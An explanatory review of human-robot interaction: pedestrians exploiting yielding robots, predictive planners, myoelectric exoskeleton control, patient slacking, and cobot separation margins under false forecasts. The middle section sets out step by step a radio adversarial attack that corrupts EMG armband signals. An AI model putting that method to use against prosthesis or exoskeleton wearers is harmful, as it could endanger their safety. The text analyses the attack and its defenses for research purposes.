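A 1% chance that the robot keeps going therefore removes the gain from pushing ahead. If the robot always yields, *p* is zero, so pushing ahead is the better choice for anyone who cares only about their own time.

If the penalty is milder, the robot has to carry it out much more often to have the same effect. Suppose a robot can't risk contact but can come uncomfortably close, and avoiding that is worth 6 units to the person. The robot would then have to keep going half the time.

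### Twenty-seven people against a real vehicle

Soni and Fox report the first test of Sequential Chicken with a real autonomous vehicle and human subjects. The vehicle, OpenPodcar2, is small and carries one passenger. It tracked the pedestrian with a depth camera, and its software predicted that the person would continue in a straight line. If the vehicle and pedestrian were predicted to reach the crossing point at about the same time, the model chose between full and half speed every half second. The vehicle could not swerve.

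Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. To keep the contests even, the experimenter, who rode in the vehicle, moved its starting point closer after the pedestrian went first and further away after the vehicle did. The volunteers were told in printed instructions that the vehicle would change its speed either to let them pass or to try to pass in front of them.

The safety precautions made the experiment quite artificial:

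- The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, which is slower than most delivery robots.
- The volunteers had to put one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them to roughly a third or a quarter of their usual walking speed.
- The experimenter had to hold down a handle to keep the vehicle moving, and releasing it cut the power to the motors.
- The volunteers knew that the experimenter would stop the vehicle if they were in danger, and that the crossing would then count as failed.

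The software removed pedestrians from the map that the vehicle normally uses to avoid obstacles, because the ordinary safety software could otherwise have stopped the vehicle before the game was over. Soni and Fox describe removing them as a severe safety risk and relied on the handle to control it.

The experiment produced 572 data points at which the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to meet. Pedestrians eventually went first in 57% of these cases and the vehicle in 43%. As the model predicts, the cumulative probability that a pedestrian had yielded rose from near zero at 4 m from the crossing point to almost one close to it. The model fit less well within the last metre, where it predicts that a pedestrian who hasn't yet yielded will do so about half the time on each turn, but nearly all did.

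The model fitted best with a collision penalty of only three seconds, far less than anyone would assign to a real traffic collision. Soni and Fox suggest that people may also have been protecting their personal space, or may have trusted the experimenter to stop the vehicle. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the model applies a single penalty whenever both players are in the same square, whether or not they touch. The vehicle was also moving too slowly to do much harm.

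The low figure is a problem for anyone who wants to use the model to deter pushing. In the single-decision calculation, if a person's penalty is one second for waiting and three for a collision, the robot has to keep going a third of the time. The vehicle's program used an assumed collision penalty of 100 seconds, for which 1% would be enough.

No volunteer was hit, but the experimenter made three emergency stops in 540 crossings. The people involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing whether the experimenter would stop the vehicle, and that they would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. The stops were few, but they are direct evidence that some people exploit a safety stop when they know it is there.

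The experiment didn't include a vehicle that always gave way, so it doesn't show whether the threat made people push ahead less. Soni and Fox cite earlier work for the claim that pedestrians learn to push in front of such vehicles. Their analysis also pools each person's 20 crossings, so it doesn't show whether people became bolder with practice.

### Would such a threat be acceptable near patients?

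A deliberate risk of collision is hard to justify in a hospital. The calculation assumes that the person has seen the robot, understands what it might do and can still stop. A patient with poor eyesight or a walking frame may meet none of these conditions. The robot would then punish them for something they didn't choose to do. A hospital robot like Aethon's TUG also moves about four times as fast as the vehicle in the experiment and can carry a heavy load.

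According to Soni and Fox, if one player is stronger, as a car is compared with a pedestrian, the model's solution makes the stronger one less likely to yield, while the pedestrian's behaviour stays the same. On a hospital ward, this would give a heavy robot more priority over a frail patient, the reverse of what most hospitals would want.

It is more defensible for the robot to intrude on someone's personal space than to risk a collision. The robot could keep moving a little longer than it does now and still stop before contact. But a close approach may frighten a confused patient or make an unsteady one step back and fall, so the tactic seems suitable, if at all, for staff-only corridors.

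Even there, a robot that reliably stops before contact can't credibly threaten a collision, and staff who meet it every day will learn this. The only deterrent left is mild discomfort, which people may get used to.

### Do people take advantage of cooperative machines?

The best evidence on motives comes from economic games in which people play for small sums against a human or a computer. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of opponent in a series of experiments. Each person played only once, so no one had a reputation to protect.

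One of the games was Chicken. If both players cooperated, each received 70 points. If only one cooperated, that player received 20 points and the other 100, and if neither did, both received nothing. A point was worth two US cents. Of those playing against a human, 69% cooperated, compared with 56% of those playing against an AI system. Similar shares expected their opponent to cooperate (67% for a human and 70% for the AI), so the difference doesn't seem to come from distrust of the machine.

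The gap was much larger when people knew that the other player had already cooperated. In the Trust game, the first player could take a safe payment or rely on the second player to share a larger one. Among second players whose partner had relied on them, 75% shared with a human but only 34% with an AI. This is closer to facing a robot that always gives way, because the robot's cooperation is certain.

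In a game called Stag Hunt, where players earn less if they betray a cooperative partner, 80% of people cooperated with the AI and 86% with a human, a difference that was not statistically significant. Karpus and colleagues conclude that people exploit machines for personal gain. They also found that people feel guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AI.

In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, the study's senior author, Ophelia Deroy, says that if a robot will cooperate "no matter what", people will use this selfishly. Her claim goes further than the Chicken result, in which most people still cooperated with the AI. The players also had no robot in front of them, no colleagues watching and no risk of being hurt. The games do support the idea that the guilt that stops people from pushing in front of each other doesn't reliably protect a robot.

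### What people do when they meet a robot

People in public places seem to yield to robots far more often than they exploit them. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours observing delivery robots and the people around them in two districts of Seoul. Pedestrians typically stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction, while the robot kept its course. Cheon and Shin call this "robot privilege".

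However, these robots did not always give way. When a person blocked the path, the robot honked or played a recorded voice asking to be let past, although it drove silently round dogs, boxes and other robots. The observations therefore don't show how pedestrians would treat a robot that silently stopped for everyone. They do suggest that a spoken request can get a robot some priority without any threat of collision.

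In the quieter, more residential district, however, some people playfully blocked the robots, and others touched their sensors. A motorcycle courier complained that "everyone touches it at least once". Staff in plain clothes followed the robots and dealt with problems, so a prank may have had less effect than it would on a robot travelling alone.

People who worked in these streets came to know the robots well. One driver knew that two of them came by together at lunchtime, and moved his cart aside for them. A security guard had noticed that the robots couldn't see sideways and had trouble at corners. Someone trying to approach a robot unseen would need this kind of knowledge. The workers Cheon and Shin describe mostly used what they knew to help the robots, but they had little to gain from stopping one.

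For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two cleaning robots for six hours at a large European airport. Here too, people made room, moving apart when one robot drove into a café queue. Another time, passengers leaving a plane surrounded a robot, and a supervisor had to drive it away. The passengers just wanted to get past, so anyone trying to trap such a robot on purpose might be hard to tell apart from an ordinary crowd.

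Stopping didn't always help the pedestrians either. One robot halted in front of two pairs of people, who hesitated and then walked round it. It started again while they were doing so, and a mother had to pull her child along to get clear. Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem. People can't tell whether a stationary robot is giving way or stuck, so they have to forecast its movement while it forecasts theirs.

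Both studies were detailed rather than statistical. Brown and colleagues selected 40 episodes for close study because they were striking or typical, so the episodes can't be used to estimate how often people obstruct a robot. Passers-by may also have behaved better because researchers were present with cameras.

Children are less restrained. Brown and colleagues mention early observations of children who discovered they could play with a robot's sensors. In a shopping mall, researchers saw children repeatedly block a social robot's path and sometimes kick or punch it. They interviewed 23 of these children, aged five to nine, and most had acted out of curiosity about the robot's reactions or for enjoyment. The economic games don't capture this motive, because these children stood to gain only a reaction from the robot.

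A robot in a mall used a statistical model to predict when children were likely to abuse it, and left before they started. This reduced the abuse, but it might create another weakness, since a child who worked out what made the robot leave could drive it away.

Adults also take advantage of robots. Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024), in *Too good to be true*, put a small humanoid robot on a table at a university in New Zealand, where it offered cookies to passers-by. An experimenter controlled it from a few metres away. Twenty-one people took cookies without permission. Nine touched the robot uninvited, and eight of them repeatedly pressed its power button. In other sessions a man made the same offer, and nobody stole from him or touched him.

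The robot responded with "Do not touch me" or told people not to take a cookie without its permission. Two people left quickly, but most of the others were amused and touched it more, until the experimenters intervened. Spoken requests don't always work, particularly when people enjoy the protest. The robot couldn't walk or avoid anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about right of way, but theft matters for robots that carry medication.

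Far more people walked past the robot than interfered with it. Besides the 30 incidents, 388 people noticed the robot and walked on, compared with 17 who did the same with the man. Some stayed more than 10 m away from the robot.

### How a ward or factory might differ

None of these observations comes from a hospital ward or a production line, where people meet the same robot every day and may have a reason to slow it down. A passer-by gains perhaps two seconds by pushing ahead of a delivery robot, but a worker whose pace depends on a cobot could get a short rest each time they make it stop, which might only require leaning towards it. A worker with a quota to meet may instead try to keep the cobot moving by staying out of its sensors' view or bypassing its safety stop.

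Frequent contact can also establish habits, like those that made the *AToM* robot more efficient at its doorway. It is sensible for a robot to rely on these habits when it and the person have no conflict of interest. But a robot that learns to expect a person to go first, and so makes way earlier, also rewards that person for pushing ahead.

Many small delays may be harder to notice than one long obstruction. If a nurse and a delivery robot meet 20 times in a shift and she always goes first, the robot may lose only a minute or two, and its log will show only correct, cautious driving. The total effect on a hospital depends on how many people do the same and how urgent the deliveries are.

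### Forecasting the person's reaction to the robot

A robot may be able to avoid constantly retreating, without threatening anyone, if its planner accounts for people also moving out of its way. D'Orazio, Samavi and colleagues (2025) built such a planner, *SM2ITH*, for wheeled robots with arms. An ordinary planner first forecasts the person's path and then fits the robot's movement around it. SM2ITH calculates both together, so each movement the robot considers comes with a forecast of how people would react to it.

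The forecast assumes that every person picks the velocity closest to the one they want, while avoiding collisions:

$$\min_z\;\lVert z-v_{\text{want}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to }z\text{ avoiding the robot, other people and obstacles}$$

Here *z* is the velocity the person chooses, and *v*<sub>want</sub> can be their latest measured velocity. The full version also limits speed and acceleration. It allows a predicted person to break the rule about avoiding the robot and other people, at a penalty, if there is no better solution. Suppose a nurse and a robot are heading towards each other. A planner that predicts she will continue in a straight line has to keep the robot out of her whole path. SM2ITH may find that if the robot moves slightly to the right, she will move slightly to the left, and both can continue.

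The team compared three versions of the planner in 80 runs on two physical robots, which fetched and placed an object while one or two people crossed the room. A motion-capture system measured everyone's position. The version that forecast people moving in a straight line made the largest detours and took longer. The version with no forecast kept closer to the best route but often cut across people's paths. With that version, the more agile robot also spent longer within 45 cm of somebody. SM2ITH balanced efficiency against distance from people. On the other robot, whose top speed is 0.3 metres per second, the three versions did not differ significantly in how close they came to people.

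In a separate test, a person deliberately walked straight at the slower robot to force it back. Both SM2ITH and the straight-line version initially planned to retreat. As the person came closer, SM2ITH found a plan for the robot to pass the person and continue towards its target, while the straight-line version kept retreating.

This result is promising but qualitative. D'Orazio and colleagues show snapshots of the encounter but do not report the number of trials, the success rate or the closest distance. The person also appears to have used only one tactic, with no sign that they had a chance to learn how the robot responded and try again.

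The method relies on people stepping aside, so its main weakness is that a determined person who knows this can refuse to. The planner's collision constraint depends on the same assumption, because it treats each person as a cylinder centred on their *predicted* position. The robot keeps measuring where the person is and can go back to retreating, but it may do so later than a robot that never assumed cooperation. A patient who can't step aside would unintentionally cause the same problem.

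SM2ITH therefore makes it harder to push the robot back by bluffing, because someone who plans to swerve at the last moment no longer gains much by approaching. It helps less against a person who will keep walking. The snapshots don't show how the robot would tell the two apart, and if it guessed wrong, its top speed of 0.3 metres per second would be too slow to outrun someone walking at a normal pace.

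## What changes when the robot is worn on the body?

When a cobot mispredicts where a worker's hand is going, it usually still has room to stop before contact. An exoskeleton or powered prosthesis is already in contact with the wearer, so when it mispredicts what the wearer intends to do, it pushes in the wrong direction or fails to push when the wearer needs it to. Stopping may not be safe either, because a powered knee that withdraws its support mid-step could make the wearer fall.

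A wearable robot such as an exoskeleton gets most of its data from the wearer's own muscles and movements. The wearer therefore influences the robot throughout the day, often without realizing, whereas a bystander can't cause a wrong forecast by feinting at it.

### From muscle signal to torque

Contracting muscles produce small voltages, which electrodes on the skin can measure. This technique is called surface electromyography, or EMG. The signal begins about 50 to 100 ms before the limb moves, which gives the controller a little time to prepare. Fu, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Myoelectric Control Systems for Upper Limb Wearable Robotic Exoskeletons and Exosuits*, reviewed 60 studies of powered arm supports that researchers had built and tested on people. The controllers mostly used one of four methods:

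- A threshold controller switches the motor on when the signal passes a set level. If the biceps works harder than it does with an empty hand, for example, the exoskeleton helps to bend the elbow.
- A proportional controller multiplies the strength of the signal by a constant to get the torque. An elbow exoskeleton of this kind, built by Lenzi and colleagues, reduced its wearers' muscular effort by 31% on average.
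- A muscle model calculates how much force the muscles should be producing, and from that the torque at the joint.
- A machine-learning controller learns from examples which signals accompany which movements. Twenty-eight of the 60 studies used this method.

The same disturbance can affect these controllers very differently. If interference makes the biceps signal 10% stronger, a proportional controller supplies 10% more torque, which the wearer may hardly notice. A controller that picks a movement from a list may be unaffected, or it may switch from bending the elbow to straightening it.

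Even accurate muscle signals can mislead a controller. Someone who tenses their arm to hold a tray steady produces a strong signal without moving, and a muscle model may treat this as the start of a movement. Some exoskeletons therefore check a second sensor. One measures how fast the elbow is turning, and another helps only if the arm is also pressing against the frame. Others track the position of the hand with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Without such a check, a wearer could deliberately start the motor by tensing.

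When Fleming, Stafford and colleagues (2021) reviewed the field in *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses*, commercial powered legs did not use muscle signals (EMG). Their sensors measure load and movement, and the software works out which phase of the step the wearer is in and adjusts the joint to suit. In research prototypes, EMG either sets the joint's torque directly or helps the software recognise what the wearer is about to do, such as climb stairs. In the second case, the leg changes its behaviour at a fixed moment, such as when the prosthetic foot leaves the ground before the first stair. These prototypes recognised the activity correctly 75% to 99% of the time, and combining EMG with mechanical sensors worked better than using either alone.

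These percentages are a poor guide to the risk of falling. Fleming and colleagues describe experiments with a powered knee in which only some wrong decisions made walking less stable. The effect depended on when in the step the error occurred and how much it changed the mechanical work done at the knee.

### A radio attack on muscle signals

An attacker with a radio transmitter may be able to corrupt a muscle signal before the device digitises it, and encryption would not prevent this. In *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-Based Gesture Recognition Networks*, Xie (2025) reports doing this to a Myo armband, a consumer device with eight electrodes. A neural network, EMGNet, used the armband's signals to recognise seven hand gestures. Xie describes physical tests in a 5 by 5 m laboratory room, whereas the attacks on pose forecasts altered stored recordings. The tests did not involve a prosthesis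 or an exoskeleton.

Xie assumes a white-box attacker who is within a few metres of the wearer with a laptop and a small programmable radio. The attack has four steps:

1. Take a sample muscle signal and follow the network's gradient to find a small change that makes EMGNet misclassify it.
2. Average that change over time and over all eight electrodes. This produces a steady mixture of tones, so the attacker doesn't have to know when the wearer will move.
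3. Transmit the tones by varying the strength of a 433 MHz radio wave. The armband's unshielded circuit board picks up the wave like an aerial.
4. Let the armband's own amplifier turn the wave back into the tones, which mix with the muscle signal.

Step 4 works because real amplifiers are slightly nonlinear, so their output includes a little of the input squared. If the radio wave is *s(t)* = *A*[1 + *k m(t)*] cos(2π*ft*), where *m* is the calculated interference, *f* the radio frequency and *k* the depth of the variation, then

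$$s(t)^2=\frac{A^2}{2}\,[1+k\,m(t)]^2\,[1+\cos(4\pi f t)]$$

The cosine oscillates much too fast for the armband to record. Filtering it out leaves a slow signal that contains *m*.

The table shows how often EMGNet still recognised the gesture. Without interference, it was right 97.8% of the time.

| Distance | Transmitter power | Calculated interference | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1 mW | 52.1% | – |
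| 1 m | 1 mW | 58.3% | 75.2% |
| 1 m | 10 mW | 38.2% | 63.0% |
| 3 m | 1 mW | 86.4% | 93.0% |
| 3 m | 10 mW | 71.8% | – |
| 5 m | 1 mW | 93.8% | – |

Forcing a specific wrong gesture was harder than causing any error. At 1 m and 1 mW, the network output the gesture the attacker wanted in 25.2% of attempts, compared with 1.1% for random noise. Brain-Hack, an earlier method that drowns out brain signals with false ones, succeeded in 5.4%. Muscle signals are at least a hundred times stronger than brain signals and much harder to drown out, so Xie adds interference at only 1% to 10% of their strength.

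These results need independent confirmation because the paper has several inconsistencies. It gives the same accuracy at 1 m, 58.3%, for two different transmitter powers. Its explanation of why the attack is feasible assumes 1 to 5 watts, at least 100 times the power reportedly used in the tests. It also gives a p-value of 0.152 for random noise, which would make a drop of more than 22 percentage points statistically insignificant even though results varied very little between runs. The paper doesn't report how many people wore the armband. Even if the figures are right, an attacker who didn't know the network would probably do worse, as Xie acknowledges.

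According to Xie, earlier attacks on EMG classifiers changed the signal only after the device had digitised it. Some used a universal perturbation, a single pattern that misleads a classifier on many inputs, so an attacker can calculate it once and reuse it. *Detecting the universal adversarial perturbations on high-density sEMG signals* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addresses how to detect such patterns in signals from dense grids of electrodes.

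An attacker could also target the device's wireless link. In a master's thesis, *Frequency Interception and Manipulation Vulnerabilities in Myoelectric-Computer Interface Signal Transmission*, Szczesniak (2025) used the same model of radio as Xie to identify three frequencies that such a link hopped between. Knowing these frequencies makes it possible to intercept the muscle data, and the thesis argues that an attacker could also send false signals.

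Xie proposed shielding the armband, monitoring its signals for anomalies and training the network on attacked signals, but tested none of these defenses. Shielding could also block the armband's own Bluetooth connection. In *EMG-Based Automatic Gesture Recognition Using Lipschitz-Regularized Neural Networks*, Neacșu, Pesquet and Burileanu instead train the classifier to have a mathematical limit on how much a small change in its input can alter its output.

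### Sweat, shifted electrodes and failed sensors

When an EMG device misreads its wearer's muscle signals, the cause is much more likely to be sweat or a shifted electrode than an attacker with a transmitter. Fatigue also lowers the frequency of the signals, and people rarely put the electrodes back in exactly the same place.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Resilience of sEMG Classifiers to Sensor Malfunction and Signal Saturation*, recorded nine people performing 13 hand postures, wrist movements and grasps on three consecutive days. Classifiers recognised about 92% of the movements when the training and test data came from the same session, but only 61% to 63% when they came from different sessions. Adding information about the signal's frequency raised the latter to 65%. Taking the sensors off and putting them on again another day therefore cost about 30 percentage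 points, not far short of the 40 that Xie reports for an attacker a metre away. (The two experiments used different gestures and classifiers, so this is only a rough comparison.)

Losing one of the five sensors seemed to matter less. Accuracy stayed above about 89% when the team simulated it. That figure is probably optimistic, because the team cut the recordings into short overlapping windows and divided them at random between training and testing. Neighbouring windows share 80% of their data, so the training data included much of the test data.

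A false sensor signal can do far more harm than no signal. Zhang and Huang (2015), in *A real-time, practical sensor fault-tolerant module for robust EMG pattern recognition*, tapped electrodes with a finger while people made hand and wrist movements. The table shows recognition accuracy for five able-bodied participants, with and without software designed to handle such faults.

| Electrodes disturbed at once (of six) | Without the software | With the software |
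|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| One | 44.5% | 96.0% |
| Two | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Three | 5.9% | 84.5% |

With three disturbed electrodes, the unprotected classifier did worse than random guessing among the seven options (about 14% accuracy).

The software checks each electrode separately. It summarises the latest 160 ms of signal in four numbers, *x*, and rejects the electrode if

$$\min_g\;(x-\mu_g)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu_g)>\tau$$

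Here μ<sub>*g*</sub> is the electrode's average reading for movement *g*, Σ describes how its readings normally vary, and τ is a threshold. The software rejects an electrode whose signal is too far from what it normally produces during any known movement, then builds a new classifier without that electrode. Recalculating the classifier from the training data took nearly a second, but Zhang and Huang found that they could instead delete the electrode's entries from the stored averages and variations, which takes less than 4 ms.

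One participant was a man born without part of his forearm. With several electrodes disturbed, the classifier's accuracy fell faster for him than for the other participants, because the signals from his forearm contained less redundant information. The classifier's decisions appeared on a screen, so the experiment doesn't show how a prosthetic hand would have behaved.

This defence would probably not stop Xie's radio attack. The interference reaches all the electrodes at once, so none would be left with a clean signal, and it may be too weak to cross the detection threshold. The software detected only about half of the disturbances at the mildest noise level Zhang and Huang tried.

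Another approach is to do nothing when the signal is unfamiliar. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-enhanced Myoelectric Control with GAN-based Open-set Recognition*, trained a network to reject movements it had not learned, while still recognising 97.6% of those it had. Doing nothing is usually safe for a prosthetic hand holding a cup, but less safe for a leg about to take the wearer's weight.

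Ordinary faults are better documented than attacks, partly because they affect every wearer and researchers can easily reproduce them by hand. None of the studies described here reports a radio attack on a wearer outside a laboratory.

### When the patient lets the robot do the work

Wearers can also take advantage of the robot's help. A patient relearning to lift an arm after a stroke may gradually put in less effort if the robot makes up the difference, which rehabilitation researchers call slacking. This would hardly matter in a warehouse exoskeleton, which is meant to save effort, but in therapy the patient's effort is a large part of the treatment.

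*Neuromotor recovery from stroke* describes a model by Reinkensmeyer, Emken and colleagues in which the nervous system weighs error against effort and adjusts the muscle force from one attempt to the next. In simplified form, the patient's force *u* on the next attempt is

$$u_{i+1}=f\,u_i+g\,e_i$$

where *e* is the shortfall in force on attempt *i*, and *g* is how strongly the patient responds to it. The factor *f* is slightly below 1, so effort fades unless an error renews it. A robot that adapts its assistance, *a*, can follow a similar rule:

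$$a_{i+1}=f_R\,a_i+g_R\,e_i,\qquad e_i=1-u_i-a_i$$

All forces here are shares of the force the movement needs. If *f<sub>R</sub>* is 1, the robot never reduces its help, so its assistance can settle only once the shortfall is zero. With no shortfall, nothing renews the patient's effort, so it fades to zero. The robot ends up doing all the work, even though the patient could have done much of it.

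The remedy is to add a forgetting term by setting *f<sub>R</sub>* below 1, so that the robot keeps withdrawing some of its help. If *f* is 0.95, *f<sub>R</sub>* is 0.8, and both *g* and *g<sub>R</sub>* are 0.4, the patient settles at 73% of the required force and the robot at 18%. Neither supplies the remaining 9%, so the arm falls a little short of its target, and this error keeps the patient working.

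The same pattern appeared in experiments with stroke patients. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* describes a robot that learned each patient's weakness from their errors in a reaching task. The patients let the robot do most of the lifting of the arm. When the researchers added a forgetting term, the patients worked harder and the tracking error rose only slightly.

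Slacking may also slow recovery. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* reports that Casadio and Sanguineti fitted a similar model to data from a clinical study and found that patients who slacked more improved less on a standard test of motor impairment. This is a correlation, and the most severely impaired patients may have both relied more on the robot and had less chance of recovering. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, written by a researcher who has studied slacking for years, mentions only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early version of the Lokomat, a gait-training robot, which did nothing to prevent slacking. In the other, a robot moved patients' wrists while the patients stayed passive.

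Patients do not always slack when a robot helps them. In *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises*, a robot adjusted its help to how smoothly two patients moved, and neither needed more help over five trials. With two patients, this shows only that slacking can be avoided. *Human-robot cooperative movement training* describes a robot that assists walking. It starts with nearly full assistance and gradually withdraws it, but responds to large errors, much as a physiotherapist might.

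*Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* defines slacking as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when errors are small. Slacking is therefore not malicious, and a patient can slack while believing that they are trying hard. The patient is also the one most harmed, unlike someone who makes a delivery robot wait.

A controller that measures only force and error can't distinguish between a patient who is slacking, one who is going limp on purpose to get through the session, and one who is exhausted. The forgetting term discourages going limp on purpose as well as slacking. In the example above, a completely passive patient would get only two-thirds of the required force from the robot, and a therapist could see the arm fall short. But an exhausted patient would get no more help than that, so someone still has to judge whether the patient can't do the movement or has stopped trying.

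## What would a wrong forecast do on a hospital ward or a production line?

If a robot fails to predict someone's approach, it may be too close to stop before touching them. If it predicts an approach that never happens, it will stop or back away for no reason, which can slow a production line or leave a delivery robot standing in a hospital corridor. The danger of a missed approach depends on how much of the robot's safety margin relies on the forecast. For cobots, engineers can calculate this with a standard formula.

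### How much room a cobot needs

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which a robot can still stop before contact. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots:

$$S_p=S_h+S_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r$$

The example in the table is an arm that moves towards a person at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily for 0.3 seconds. The values for *C*, *Z<sub>d</sub>* and *Z<sub>r</sub>* are invented for illustration.

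| Term | What it covers | Example (m) |
|---|---|---|
| *S<sub>h</sub>* | How far the person can move while the robot reacts and brakes | 0.64 |
| *S<sub>r</sub>* | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 |
| *S<sub>s</sub>* | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 |
| *C* | How far a hand or foot can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.10 |
| *Z<sub>d</sub>* | Uncertainty about the person's position | 0.08 |
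| *Z<sub>r</sub>* | Uncertainty about the robot's own position | 0.02 |
| *S<sub>p</sub>* | Total | 1.09 |

The person's share of the distance, 0.64 m, is how far they would walk in 0.4 seconds at 1.6 metres per second. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives this walking speed as the default when the robot doesn't monitor how fast people move. At the 2 metres per second that Thumm and colleagues assumed for any part of the body, the person's share would be 0.80 m.

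Strictly, the person's share is an integral:

$$S_h=\int_{t_0}^{t_0+T_r+T_s} v_h(t)\,dt$$

Here *v<sub>h</sub>* is the person's speed towards the robot, *T<sub>r</sub>* the robot's reaction time and *T<sub>s</sub>* its braking time. The integral runs from now until the arm has stopped, so it requires an assumption about the person's future speed. Assuming a constant 1.6 metres per second is cautious. A forecast can be more precise, but it can also be wrong.

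The person's movement is often the largest term. It makes up 0.85 m of the 1.17 m in an example from *Safe physical HRI* (2019), and 1.12 m of the 1.90 m in one from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026). Forecasting that movement can therefore save a lot of space, but with a lot of protection lost if the forecast is false.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula from clause 5.5.4 of the 2016 technical specification to Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025, the main standard for industrial robot applications. The annex is normative, so anyone claiming to follow the standard must now apply the formula. It gives minimum distances, and *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) notes that installers need to enlarge them to suit the sensors and risks of each site.

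### How much margin a false forecast removes

If the forecasting model predicts that the person in the example will approach at only 0.5 metres per second, the robot reserves 0.20 m for the person's movement instead of 0.64 m. The total separation distance falls from 1.09 m to 0.65 m, so the arm can safely work 0.44 m closer to the person if the forecast is right.

If the person is actually approaching at 1.6 metres per second, the arm starts to stop when they are 0.65 m apart, but it would need 0.89 m to avoid contact. They touch about 0.27 seconds later, while the arm is still moving at 0.44 metres per second. This happens even with perfect sensors and with the whole 20 cm set aside for sensing and position errors available for stopping.

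The false forecast has to last only 0.17 seconds. The gap between person and arm shrinks by 2.6 m every second, so in that time it falls from 1.09 m, where the arm should have started to stop, to 0.65 m, where it actually starts. At 25 frames a second, that is four or five false forecasts in a row. A single false forecast would let the gap shrink by about 10 cm before the arm started to stop, which the allowances might cover.

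Many cobots slow down as somebody approaches instead of stopping at one fixed distance. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) rearranges the formula to give the highest speed allowed at each distance. At a gap of 0.65 m, the example's figures allow the arm to approach the person at up to 0.45 m/s under the default assumption, but up to 1 m/s under the false forecast.

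The same error is harmless if the robot can use a forecast only to add margin:

$$v_h=\max(1.6,\;v_{\text{forecast}})$$

The robot now reserves 0.64 m even with the false forecast of 0.5 metres per second. A false forecast of 2.5 metres per second would make it reserve 1.00 m and stop 36 cm too early, which wastes time but doesn't bring the arm any closer to the person. *Spatio-Temporal Avoidance of Predicted Occupancy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) describes a system with a similar effect, which uses the forecast only to plan while a separate safety controller limits the arm's speed.

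However, a robot that can only add margin gives up the space that the forecast was meant to save. Thumm and colleagues' cobot gains its extra room because its forecast regions are smaller than the worst-case ones. The rule also depends on an accurate measurement of the person's current position. If an intruder has altered that measurement, the robot will misjudge the gap even if its safety margin is correct.

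Parts of the calculation other than the forecast can also be wrong. In the example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, weaker brakes, a slower reaction and less certain sensing together add 0.96 m to the required distance of 1.90 m, about twice what the false forecast removes here. The brakes alone add 0.70 m.

### Why pose errors don't fit into the formula

An error from the attacks on recorded poses, such as the 178 mm that Duan and colleagues caused in HRI, can't be subtracted from the margin. They removed the body's overall position from the recordings, so the forecasts only describe how the joints move relative to the body. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second comes 64 cm closer in 0.4 seconds, and such a forecast could miss this entirely and still have an error of zero.

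The average error over all joints can also be small even when the error in one joint is dangerous. If a forecast misplaces one wrist by 44 cm and gets the other 12 joints of Thumm and colleagues' stick figure exactly right, the mean joint error is 34 mm, which is less than the 57 to 59 mm that standard predictors average when forecasting 400 ms ahead without any attack.

To set a safe distance, an engineer needs to know how often and how far the forecast can err in the dangerous direction for the nearest body part. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) argues that, for cars, reducing rare large errors could be useful even if the average error barely improves, but that fewer large errors are not proof of fewer collisions.

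### Missed approaches and false alarms

Reducing one of these two errors usually increases the other. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, measured both on public video of pedestrians. They placed simulated, stationary robots in two recorded scenes and checked whether each would stop when someone came within 50 cm. The software estimated people's current positions rather than forecasting their paths, but a stopping rule based on a forecast faces the same trade-off.

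In the table, "false alarms" is the share of time a robot stood still while nobody was within 50 cm, and "missed" is the share of dangerous moments when it didn't stop.

| Stopping rule | False alarms, Zara01 | Missed, Zara01 | False alarms, Hotel | Missed, Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated distance | 1.1% | 40.6% | 1.1% | 71.4% |
| Estimated distance with a margin for uncertainty | 11.7% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 46.7% |
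| Sideways distance only | 20.6% | 13.0% | 14.6% | 51.2% |

The margin prevented many of the dangers that had been missed but produced at least ten times as many false alarms. It couldn't prevent the rest, often because the software hadn't detected the person. The software found only 43% of the pedestrians in one scene and 26% in the other. The cameras were fixed high above the ground, a difficult angle for this software, so these rates may not apply to a robot's own camera. Still, they show that an attacker may do more damage by removing a person from the data than by shifting the person's position slightly.

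In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) observed a missed approach on a physical robot that was not under attack. Their controller uses the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person will come while the arm brakes. In just over four hours of simulated work, it completed 789 laps of a pick-and-place path, compared with 41 for a conventional monitor that assumes a constant approach speed. Part of this gain came from the new controller being able to leave its path, which the conventional one could not do.

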